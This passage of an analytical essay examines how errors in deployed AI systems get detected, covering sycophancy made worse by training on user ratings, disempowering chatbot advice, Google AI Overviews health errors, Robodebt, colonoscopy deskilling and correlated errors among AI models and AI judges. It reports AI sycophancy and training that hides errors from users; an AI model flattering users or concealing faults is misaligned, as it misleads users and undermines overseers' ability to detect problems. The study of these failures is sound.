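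He also describes faults that take too long to appear. Lead made petrol engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory trial of the fuel would have revealed what it did to people. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population, and public use of the fuel was in effect that test. In the model of detection used earlier, *L* was several decades, and adding more drivers did not shorten it. The example isn't perfect, because people had long known that lead was poisonous and some doctors warned against the fuel in the 1920s. Part of the delay was a failure to act on those warnings.

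His last argument, taken from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that trial and error improves only what people can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. That method can't help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Cheng's experiments show a similar gap between advice that people rate highly and advice that helps them see their own part in a quarrel.

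In the comments on Wentworth's essay, one reader objected that he had set up a false choice between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. The reader argued that training on feedback partly fixes problems and partly hides them. If the difficulty of making AI safe is a matter of degree, the fixes might be enough to determine whether it succeeds, and the reader thought they would help as long as developers did not overuse the method. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the problems people can easily see anyway, because their customers demand it, and that a little more of this work is very unlikely to decide the outcome. He put the probability that iteration fails to make highly advanced AI safe close to 1. The reader pointed out that Christiano, on whom Wentworth had relied, was far less pessimistic.

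For everyday errors, the reader's view is more useful because it turns the dispute into a question about quantities. In the earlier model, repair lowers *p*, the chance of an error, and hiding lowers *r*, the share of cases that people report. The product with 100 million uses a day had an error that was detected after one day and 1,000 victims. If training halves *p* but also makes the remaining cases so plausible that *r* falls to a tenth of its previous value, detection takes 20 days. The error then harms 500 people a day instead of 1,000, but it harms 10,000 before anyone detects it. If nobody would have acted on the reports, however, the training halves the harm.

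A company cannot work out this balance from complaints, because they fall in both cases. It has to check a random sample of answers using a method that does not depend on users noticing the errors.

Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will favour, then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, also favoured disempowering ones. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had it write up to 32 answers to each, and kept the answer that the preference model scored highest. The share of kept answers that were disempowering hardly changed as the number to choose from grew, which suggests that the preference model neither favoured nor reliably disfavoured them.

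So this reward was less harmful than raw thumbs ratings might have been, but it was not much use as a fix. The result comes from artificial prompts and one preference model, and the researchers admit that the AI grading the answers was inconsistent. The GPT-4o update also only partly supports Wentworth. Training on ratings made the sycophancy worse, as he would expect, but also so obvious that users exposed it in a weekend. If the same reward had influenced training less, the sycophancy might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

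### The advantage of asking at scale

The optimists' best reply is that large-scale use also made the disempowerment study possible. A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about eight severe cases of distorted belief and one or two of distorted action. The 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December contained roughly 1,150 of the first and 250 of the second, enough to compare subjects and to describe how the conversations developed. Medicine has no routine way to examine 1.5 million private consultations from one week. The researchers also published their prompts and rating scales, so other AI companies can look for the same pattern in their own products.

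This is strong evidence against the claim that errors users like must stay hidden, but weaker evidence that deployment reveals them quickly. Anthropic researchers had described Clio in 2024, and the rated conversations show the rise beginning around June 2025, but the study did not appear until January 2026. The delay came from the time it took somebody to ask the question and do the analysis, and more users would not have shortened it. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, the researchers had to rely on conversations that users had chosen to rate in order to look back over a year.

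The method mostly finds what its designers decide to look for. The software grouped conversations only after Opus had sorted them into categories the researchers had chosen in advance. When the researchers looked for people who treated Claude as a master, the classifier mistakenly included people who made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues had not set out to study this second group, and they suggest the behavior might harm users differently, by inflating their sense of authority.

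Clio also analysed each conversation separately, so it could not follow a user from one to the next. If a user loses a friend over a message that Claude drafted, the loss counts as actual harm only if the user returns to the same conversation and says what happened.

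## Errors whose damage appears outside the product

Telemetry can show that someone read an answer, but not what they did next. If the answer does harm, the damage may appear outside the product, as a medical problem, a financial loss or a skill that fades over months. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, have contained both errors that any reader could see and errors that only a specialist could recognise.

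### Pizza glue and liver tests

Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that they would reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week. Users soon posted screenshots of absurd answers. One suggested glue to make cheese stick to a pizza, and another gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat. About two weeks after the launch, Google published a post, *AI Overviews*, that traced the rock advice to satire republished by a geological software firm. Hardly any other website had addressed the question, so the system had little else to summarise.

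Google had tested AI Overviews on sample queries and on a share of real searches, and had asked testers to provoke bad answers. But almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Google conceded that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". By then it had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum posts and tighter rules on when a health search produces an Overview. This is a clear success for learning from use, though staff also had to weed out many faked screenshots.

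Less obvious errors still got through the tighter rules. In January 2026, the Guardian reported misleading health advice in several AI Overviews. According to The Independent, one answered the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts feared that seriously ill people would think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

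Later that month Google removed the Overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that neither search still produced one. According to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*, Google said that it does not comment on individual removals and that it makes "broad improvements" when Overviews miss context. But Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still brought up the same misleading summaries, Android Authority reported.

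Nobody outside Google knows when the liver answers first appeared, so outsiders can't calculate the detection lag. Users were unlikely to report these errors because people who look up a normal range usually don't know it already, whereas almost everyone can see that eating rocks is a bad idea. Like the tenant who got bad advice about a lease, a wrongly reassured reader has no reason to complain at the time.

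### Testing answers without seeing outcomes

Oumi, an AI start-up working for the New York Times, has since analysed AI Overviews' answers to 4,326 searches. It judged 85% of the answers correct when Overviews ran on Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% when they ran on Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google objected that the questions came from a benchmark that contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder notes that the benchmark's makers also picked questions that at least one AI model got wrong, so the error rate for ordinary searches may be lower.

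Health questions gave more worrying results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a chatbot test in which doctors list what a good answer should contain and, for many questions, specific false or dangerous claims it should avoid. One such claim is that a patient taking a drug that can become toxic within days should have blood levels checked every two weeks. Of the 2,065 Overviews for which doctors had listed claims to avoid, 22.2% made at least one. The share was higher, at 28%, among those that had passed a general check for factual errors.

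These percentages are rough, because an AI model, GPT-4.1, did the grading and the questions are longer than most searches. Agnoli and colleagues advise against reading their results as absolute measures of quality. But they found that missing content, not false statements, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, and readers are unlikely to notice a missing warning. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had earlier examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the vast majority of Overviews in that audit left out basic medical safeguards.

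Checking whether an answer matches its sources is much easier than checking whether it is medically sound. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared 98,020 claims from trending searches with the pages cited for them and found that the pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. In the health study, however, an Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. Someone who monitored only the citations would therefore have had little chance of identifying the dangerous answers.

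All these researchers could grade what Google displayed. None of them could see whether a reader had missed an appointment because of it.

### Two sets of records

A poisoning case shows how hard it can be to trace harm back to an AI's answer. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never established exactly what it had told him.

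DeVerna and colleagues argue that health advice from chatbots leaves less evidence than other kinds. A doctor writes notes, a suspected drug reaction can lead to a report, and regulators can look at a misleading advertisement. Only the company that runs a chatbot can see its conversations, and a user may never connect a late diagnosis with one of them. The researchers explain convincingly why such harm would go unseen, but they can't show how much of it there is. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

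Specialists in monitoring make a similar distinction. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) separates information about how people use AI from information about its effects on them, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts data on impacts and incidents in its own category. To discover harm outside the product, somebody has to link records of who used which version, and when, to records of what happened to those people afterwards, and collect the same outcomes for a comparison group.

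*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that monitoring eventually extend to health outcomes, but warns that separately held data and privacy concerns make this difficult. Many people would reasonably object if a chatbot company could look up their medical records. DeVerna and colleagues propose that users have a right to retrieve their health conversations to show a doctor, and that someone collect and investigate the harmful ones as regulators do with drug reactions. This would have helped the doctors in the bromide case, but it would do less for patients who never suspect the chatbot. Doctors also already fail to report most of the drug reactions they see.

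Hebditch's charity, now called Liver UK, cites a figure that six in ten British clinicians have had to correct AI-generated misinformation (Liver UK, 2026). In November 2026 it joined other large health charities in asking the British government to monitor how such information affects patient safety. The figure doesn't show how often clinicians make these corrections or whether patients had already acted on the misinformation.

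### A health score that predicted cost

Where researchers have had both sets of records, they have found errors that did not show up in the product's own figures. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes with more attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

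The programmes were for patients with the greatest medical need, but the score's designers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs. Costs are easy to find in insurance records and are usually higher for sicker people. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The score therefore made them look healthier than they were, even though it did not use race as an input.

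A standard accuracy check would have been reassuring, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Obermeyer and colleagues could look further because they had records from a large academic hospital that linked the scores of nearly 50,000 patients to their later diagnoses, test results and bills. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that selecting equally ill patients equally often would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

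The researchers took the result to the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. When the researchers and the company changed the score to predict health as well as cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The study measured only this change in the score and did not follow patients to see whether it made anyone healthier.

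The manufacturer evidently had enough data to find the error itself, but someone had to question whether cost was the right thing to predict. Similarly, someone at Anthropic had to think to look for disempowerment in conversations that users had rated highly.

### Complaints that officials discounted

Joining records can also cause harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, matched tax records with welfare records to find people the government had overpaid. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it automatically repeated the same mistake in a very large number of cases.

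Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records gave income for longer periods, often a year. The scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The year's income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and to owe money. Recipients had to disprove such figures, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, the department could use the average and demand repayment.

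People noticed this error, and many complained. When the government automated the process in 2016, it went from opening about 20,000 cases a year to opening as many as 20,000 a week. By early 2017 recipients were protesting to the department, journalists and members of parliament. Some staff who handled the cases also objected.

A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes investigated what had happened to these warnings. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. The Commission found that those in charge had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that there was later dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services,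 had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to distract from and discourage criticism. Two mothers told the Commission that their sons had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He made the same ruling in four more cases that year. An appeal by the department would have led to a public judgment, but it did not appeal and carried on with the scheme. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021 a judge of that court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

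If Carney's first ruling counts as detection, the error took about 20 months to detect and the government took another 32 to stop. But the government's own lawyers had seen the problem before the first debt notice went out. More complaints or better telemetry would have helped little, because the officials who received the evidence had savings targets to meet and discounted it. The people affected also couldn't switch to another provider, as Anthropic's dissatisfied programmers could.

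### Doctors with the AI switched off

A product can also do harm that appears only when people stop using it. Some hospitals use AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, to highlight possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's quality in these examinations is the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, a 2014 study, Douglas Corley and colleagues found that each additional percentage point in this rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of a later bowel cancer.

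Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises this rate while it is on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, August 2025), examined the rate when AI was off. Four Polish centres had introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and doctors then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

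Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may have left the doctors less focused and less motivated when they worked without it.

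The figures don't establish that AI caused the lower rate. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, though it may be long enough to get into the habit of waiting for the computer to point things out.

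Another of the study's figures is hard to explain by lost skill alone. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI's help. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because they had no comparison group of doctors at similar centres who never received the AI.

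The study still provides a useful warning, but it can do so only because laboratories examine the tissue doctors remove and hospitals keep the results. The AI's own usage records would not include examinations in which nobody turned it on. Even with good hospital data, more than three years passed between the study's last examination, in March 2022, and its publication.

### Planning to measure slow change

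A company can build the missing comparison into a product from the start. *Focusing on the Long-term*, a 2015 paper by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google, describes how to do this for ads in search results. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them all, which the paper calls ads blindness. A short A/B test may end before that happens.

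The researchers therefore randomly divided users into two groups and compared them over three periods. The table shows the design for a test of extra advertisements.

| Period | Control group sees | Test group sees | What a difference in clicks per advertisement reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Usual advertisements | Usual advertisements | Chance, or a fault in how the groups were formed |
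| During | Usual advertisements | Extra advertisements | The extra advertisements themselves, plus any learning |
| After | Usual advertisements | Usual advertisements | What users learned during the test |

Suppose that in the last period the control group clicks on 50 of every 1,000 advertisements and the test group on 47. Both groups now see the same thing, so the 6% gap comes from their different histories. (These figures are invented, as are those in the next example.)

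This design measures learning only after the test has ended, when users may have begun to unlearn what they learned. To follow learning as it happened, the researchers added a group whose members changed every day. Each day, this group and the long-term test group see the same extra advertisements, but only the long-term group has been seeing them for weeks. The difference between their click rates measures what the long-term group has learned so far.

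Hohnhold and colleagues described learning as a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. If *U* is the eventual effect and *τ* sets the pace, the effect after *t* days is

*U*(*t*) = *U* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)).

With a *τ* of 60 days, a two-week test would pick up about 21% of the eventual effect and a 90-day test about 78%. Once researchers have estimated the curve, they can project the full effect without waiting for it. The researchers also found that the quality of the ads people had seen and clicked on largely determined whether they became blind to ads, and used this to build a model that predicted long-term effects from short-term measurements. Google later halved the advertising in its mobile search results, a change it would probably have rejected if it had relied on a short test of revenue alone.

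The method has practical weaknesses. Google tracked browsers with cookies, small files that identify a returning visitor. People who delete cookies or switch devices may move between groups, which makes the learned effect look smaller than it is. A company must also set up the groups before it gives the change to everyone.

More importantly, Google could see this slow change in its own click data, and it had a financial reason to look because it earns nothing from users who ignore ads. The harm from a misleading range for liver test results does not show up in that data, and Google has no similar financial reason to look for it.

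Hospitals are better placed to copy the design, since they already record what their doctors find. They could choose at random which doctors receive the AI, wait six months, and then have both groups work without it for a few weeks. By the rule for sizing A/B tests, detecting a difference as large as the Polish one would take about 900 examinations in each group, and more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. During those weeks, some patients would go without a tool that might have found a growth.

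## The same mistake everywhere at once

The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. Such groups become harder to find as more hospitals buy the same product. But when identical systems fail together, the error can be impossible to miss, as when a faulty security update disabled millions of computers in July 2024.

### A thousand clinics

Suppose 1,000 clinics treat the same condition, and each works out its own rule for dosing a drug. Each rule has a 5% chance of being wrong. On average 50 clinics err, and usually between 36 and 64 do. Now suppose that all the clinics use one AI model, which also has a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that no clinic errs and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

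Suppose each clinic treats 200 patients a year, and 2% of them have a serious complication under a correct rule and 4% under a wrong one. With separate rules, a clinic that errs averages eight complications a year instead of four. One such year proves little, because about one sound clinic in 20 will have at least eight by chance. Over five years the clinic averages 40 instead of 20, and a sound clinic would almost never reach 40 by chance. The 950 sound clinics show what is normal, so the others stand out. Somebody still has to collect the figures, and there may be 50 different mistakes to trace and repair.

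If all the clinics follow one wrong model, complications across the country rise from about 77 a week to about 154. The increase would show within a week or two, provided the clinics had counted complications before adopting the model and nothing else had changed. Investigators could then rerun the same case and see the model produce the wrong dose, which is harder to do with a doctor, and fixing the model would fix the error at every clinic.

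The shared model loses this advantage without an earlier record. If the drug and the model came into use together, every clinic would report complications in 4% of patients, and doctors would take 4% to be the drug's normal rate. Data from more patients would make that figure more precise without showing that it should be 2%. Something similar could happen if clinics adopted the model over years in which their patients also changed.

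A worried patient can ask a second clinic. If the clinics have separate rules, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 400. If they share a model, it is 1 in 20, and the second clinic's agreement will reassure the patient. Real clinics may buy from different AI companies, which puts the chance somewhere between these two figures. A second model then helps less if it often makes the same mistakes as the first.

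### Different companies, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face's, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairings.

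Two good models often agree because both are right, so on the leaderboards the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The researchers estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies would share about 60% of their wrong answers, compared with about 74% for two that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Clinics that each chose one of the best models available would therefore tend to choose models that make many of the same mistakes.

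Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that even independent models will fail together on such questions. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Shared difficulty also complicates the evidence from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of 568 yes-or-no questions about events, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but a surprising event would lead independent forecasters to make the same error too.

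Nobody can observe a question's difficulty directly, so Jo and colleagues infer it from how many models get the question wrong. A blind spot that every model shares therefore looks like a hard question, which is why they do not conclude that the models are independent. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. On Helm they could not tell shared blind spots from hard questions. On Hugging Face, where the models were more varied, the remaining pattern followed who had built each model, which they take as a sign of real monoculture. The clinics have the same problem, because if they all make the same mistake, the condition just seems hard to treat.

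### Models that check other models

AI companies and researchers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, since people cannot read millions of conversations. Anthropic's disempowerment study, for example, used Claude to rate conversations with Claude. If the grading model has the same fault as the model it grades, it will miss the errors that fault causes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges, built from five small open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), to choose the better of two answers. They then calculated how many independent judges the ten were worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, that number is

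*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The measured correlation between the ten judges was 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. That number would range from ten with no correlation to one with perfect correlation.

Three much stronger models from competing companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judged correctly about 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When the researchers adjusted for how hard the small models had found each item, the correlation among the strong models they tested hardly changed. That partly answers the objection about difficulty, although the items weak models find hard may not be the ones strong models find hard.

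An AI judge that is built differently may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested judges that return only a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. In the cases where one such judge, Jev, was most confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the models hadn't been told about.

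Taking a majority vote among models can even be less accurate than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that erred usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote those that were right.

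Agreement is better evidence in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they were marked unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Two of those six were grading mistakes. Agreement looks less reliable in medicine. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in three medical tests. All eight agreed on more than half of the questions, and between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. The two studies used different models, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

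*Unanimously Wrong* also tested ways to overturn unanimous wrong answers. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it counterevidence from retrieval changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Outside evidence therefore helped much more than asking the model to argue against itself, but it left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

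### How a better tool can make decisions worse

A shared system can do damage without having a particular fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking.

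Two firms that share an algorithm can lose a good candidate more often than if they used their own recruiters, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter. In an invented example, the firms each hire one of three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. Each recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does so 65%, 20% and 15% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so they lose the excellent candidate 15% of the time. If they use their own recruiters, the first firm misses the excellent candidate 40% of the time. The second firm's recruiter then makes a fresh judgment and prefers that candidate to the remaining ordinary one 70% of the time, so both firms miss the excellent candidate only 12% of the time.

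When both firms use the algorithm, each has a 42.5% chance of getting the excellent candidate. A firm that switched back to its recruiter by itself would have a 42.25% chance, so neither has a reason to switch. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap can arise under fairly general conditions, though some ways of modelling the rankings avoid it. In one of their examples, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. They warn that such a loss may be hard to notice because nothing dramatic happens. Each firm sees a reasonable new employee and never learns about the person both passed over.

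The loss has a limit in many cases. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. They proved that firms acting in their own interest still get at least half the best achievable total, and they consider this result reassuring. Their proof assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If a source violates this assumption badly enough, the loss has no limit, so the result is least reassuring for a shared system with a serious systematic error.

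In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) counted the people failed by every system that judged them, then divided that count by the number expected if the systems failed people independently. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three should fail about one person in 1,000. If all three actually fail one in 100, the ratio is 10.

The researchers used census and credit records to train groups of models, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people than models trained on separate samples, though their average error rates were nearly identical. An auditor who checked each system separately would have missed the difference. Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects. In one test on photographs, models adapted from a shared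 model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch on a smaller collection.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem with their résumé ratings. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but neither a rejected applicant nor a firm that sees only its own decisions can tell whether that was the reason or the models made the same mistake.

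### What doctors learned from their differences

Medicine has often found its mistakes because doctors disagreed. In the 1940s, premature babies began to go blind from a condition in which scar tissue formed behind the lens of the eye. In 1951 the Melbourne paediatrician Kate Campbell compared hospitals that used oxygen differently. Where staff gave oxygen freely, about 19% of the babies developed the condition, compared with about 7% where staff gave it sparingly. A randomised trial in American hospitals confirmed in 1954 that too much oxygen was the cause. By then around 10,000 children had lost their sight. Campbell could not have made her comparison if every hospital had given oxygen equally freely.

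Comparing hospitals that already treat patients differently is called a natural experiment, because nobody set up the differences as a test. It is weaker than a trial, since the hospitals may also have different patients, but it can still show where doctors are guessing. In 1973, John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn reported that surgeons in one part of Vermont removed tonsils at more than ten times the rate of surgeons in another. Differences in illness could hardly explain such a gap, so many children were probably having needless operations or missing useful ones.

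### The case for diversifying on purpose

Health authorities usually try to reduce variation in treatment by issuing guidelines. In work including *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009) and *Patient Care under Uncertainty* (2019), the economist Charles Manski argues that this may be a mistake when nobody knows which treatment is best. Giving similar patients different treatments limits the damage from a wrong choice, much as an investor limits losses by holding shares in several companies. Comparing the patients' results can also show which treatment works best.

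Suppose an old treatment succeeds in a share *a* of patients, and all anyone knows about a new one is that its success rate lies between *l* and *u*, with *a* somewhere in between. Doctors give the new treatment to a share *s* of patients. If it is as bad as it could be, they lose *s*(*a* − *l*) compared with the best choice. If it is as good as it could be, they lose (1 − *s*)(*u* − *a*) by not using it more. The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

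*s* = (*u* − *a*) / (*u* − *l*).

If the old treatment works for 60% of patients and the new one for somewhere between 40% and 90%, then *s*, the share of patients given the new treatment, is 60%. The greatest possible loss is 12 successes per 100 patients, compared with 20 if everyone got the new treatment and 30 if nobody did. When doctors assign the treatments at random, the results soon narrow the range, and the doctors can change the split. Manski calls this adaptive diversification.

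The rule suits a planner who wants to avoid the worst regrets. One willing to put probabilities on the outcomes might give everyone the treatment with the higher expected success, unless they also wanted to learn from comparing the treatments. Patients may object that people with the same illness are getting different care. Random assignment at least gives everyone the same chance of getting each treatment, though some will do worse than others.

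The same reasoning supports using several AI models across a health service. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave leading models 50 medical dilemmas in which more than one choice was reasonable. Each model chose very consistently when asked again, but different models had different priorities. A patient who keeps asking one chatbot will hear much the same view each time. But using several models protects against factual mistakes only to the extent that their errors differ, and the three strong judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were together worth less than one and a half independent judges.

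### Doctors copy one another too

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that doctors are not independent either, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. After the 1954 trial, hospitals restricted oxygen so widely that many premature babies who needed it probably died. In 1973 the physiologist Kenneth Cross made a rough estimate that about 16 babies had died for every one whose sight was saved. The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts also spread through many countries at once. One early clue that it was wrong came in 1985, when the paediatrician D. P. Davies reported that cot deaths were rare in Hong Kong, where most parents put babies on their backs.

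Human specialists may be even more alike in their mistakes than AI models are. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared dermatologists with AI models on the same images of skin disease. Within each group, members tended to fail on the same cases, and the overlap was greater among the dermatologists. Doctors and models may also share mistakes with each other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model trained largely on human medical writing may absorb the habits of thought that mislead doctors, and recommends testing both on the same cases before relying on one to catch the other's errors.

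Doctors don't judge entirely independently of one another either, and they have shared errors. But there were usually some exceptions, such as the Melbourne hospitals that used oxygen sparingly and the Hong Kong parents who put their babies to sleep on their backs. A single model used everywhere would leave fewer exceptions, unless somebody created them.

With A/B tests, a developer can do that more easily than a medical profession can. Random assignment removes the main weakness of natural experiments, but the versions must differ enough that they don't all make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues trained a judge twice from the same starting model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The second copy added the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent judge to their panel. Comparing slight variants of one model would miss any error they all share, as a staged release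 would.

Weaker models could be useful here because they make different errors from strong ones. The correlation between the strong and small judges' errors was only about 0.07. Adding five small judges to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three strongest commercial judges alone. That suggests using the strong models' answers and having a person check the cases where the small models disagree with them.

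To compare outcomes, some clinics would have to use an unrelated model or none at all, and somebody would have to record what happened to their patients. Manski's argument justifies that arrangement while nobody knows which option is best. Once one model is clearly better on average, under his rule every clinic would use it, leaving no comparison group that might expose its remaining mistakes.

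## When harm outruns the people watching

People usually notice when a mistake happens everywhere at once, but by then it may have done most of its damage. Taking an hour to notice an error can ruin a stockbroker whose software is trading on its own.

The lag matters most when the rate of harm grows. Suppose an error harms 10 people an hour. It harms 60 people if staff stop it after 6 hours and 120 if they stop it after 12. Now suppose the error spreads, harming 10 people in the first hour, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and so on. It harms 630 people in 6 hours and 40,950 in 12, so doubling the lag multiplies the total harm by 65 instead of 2.

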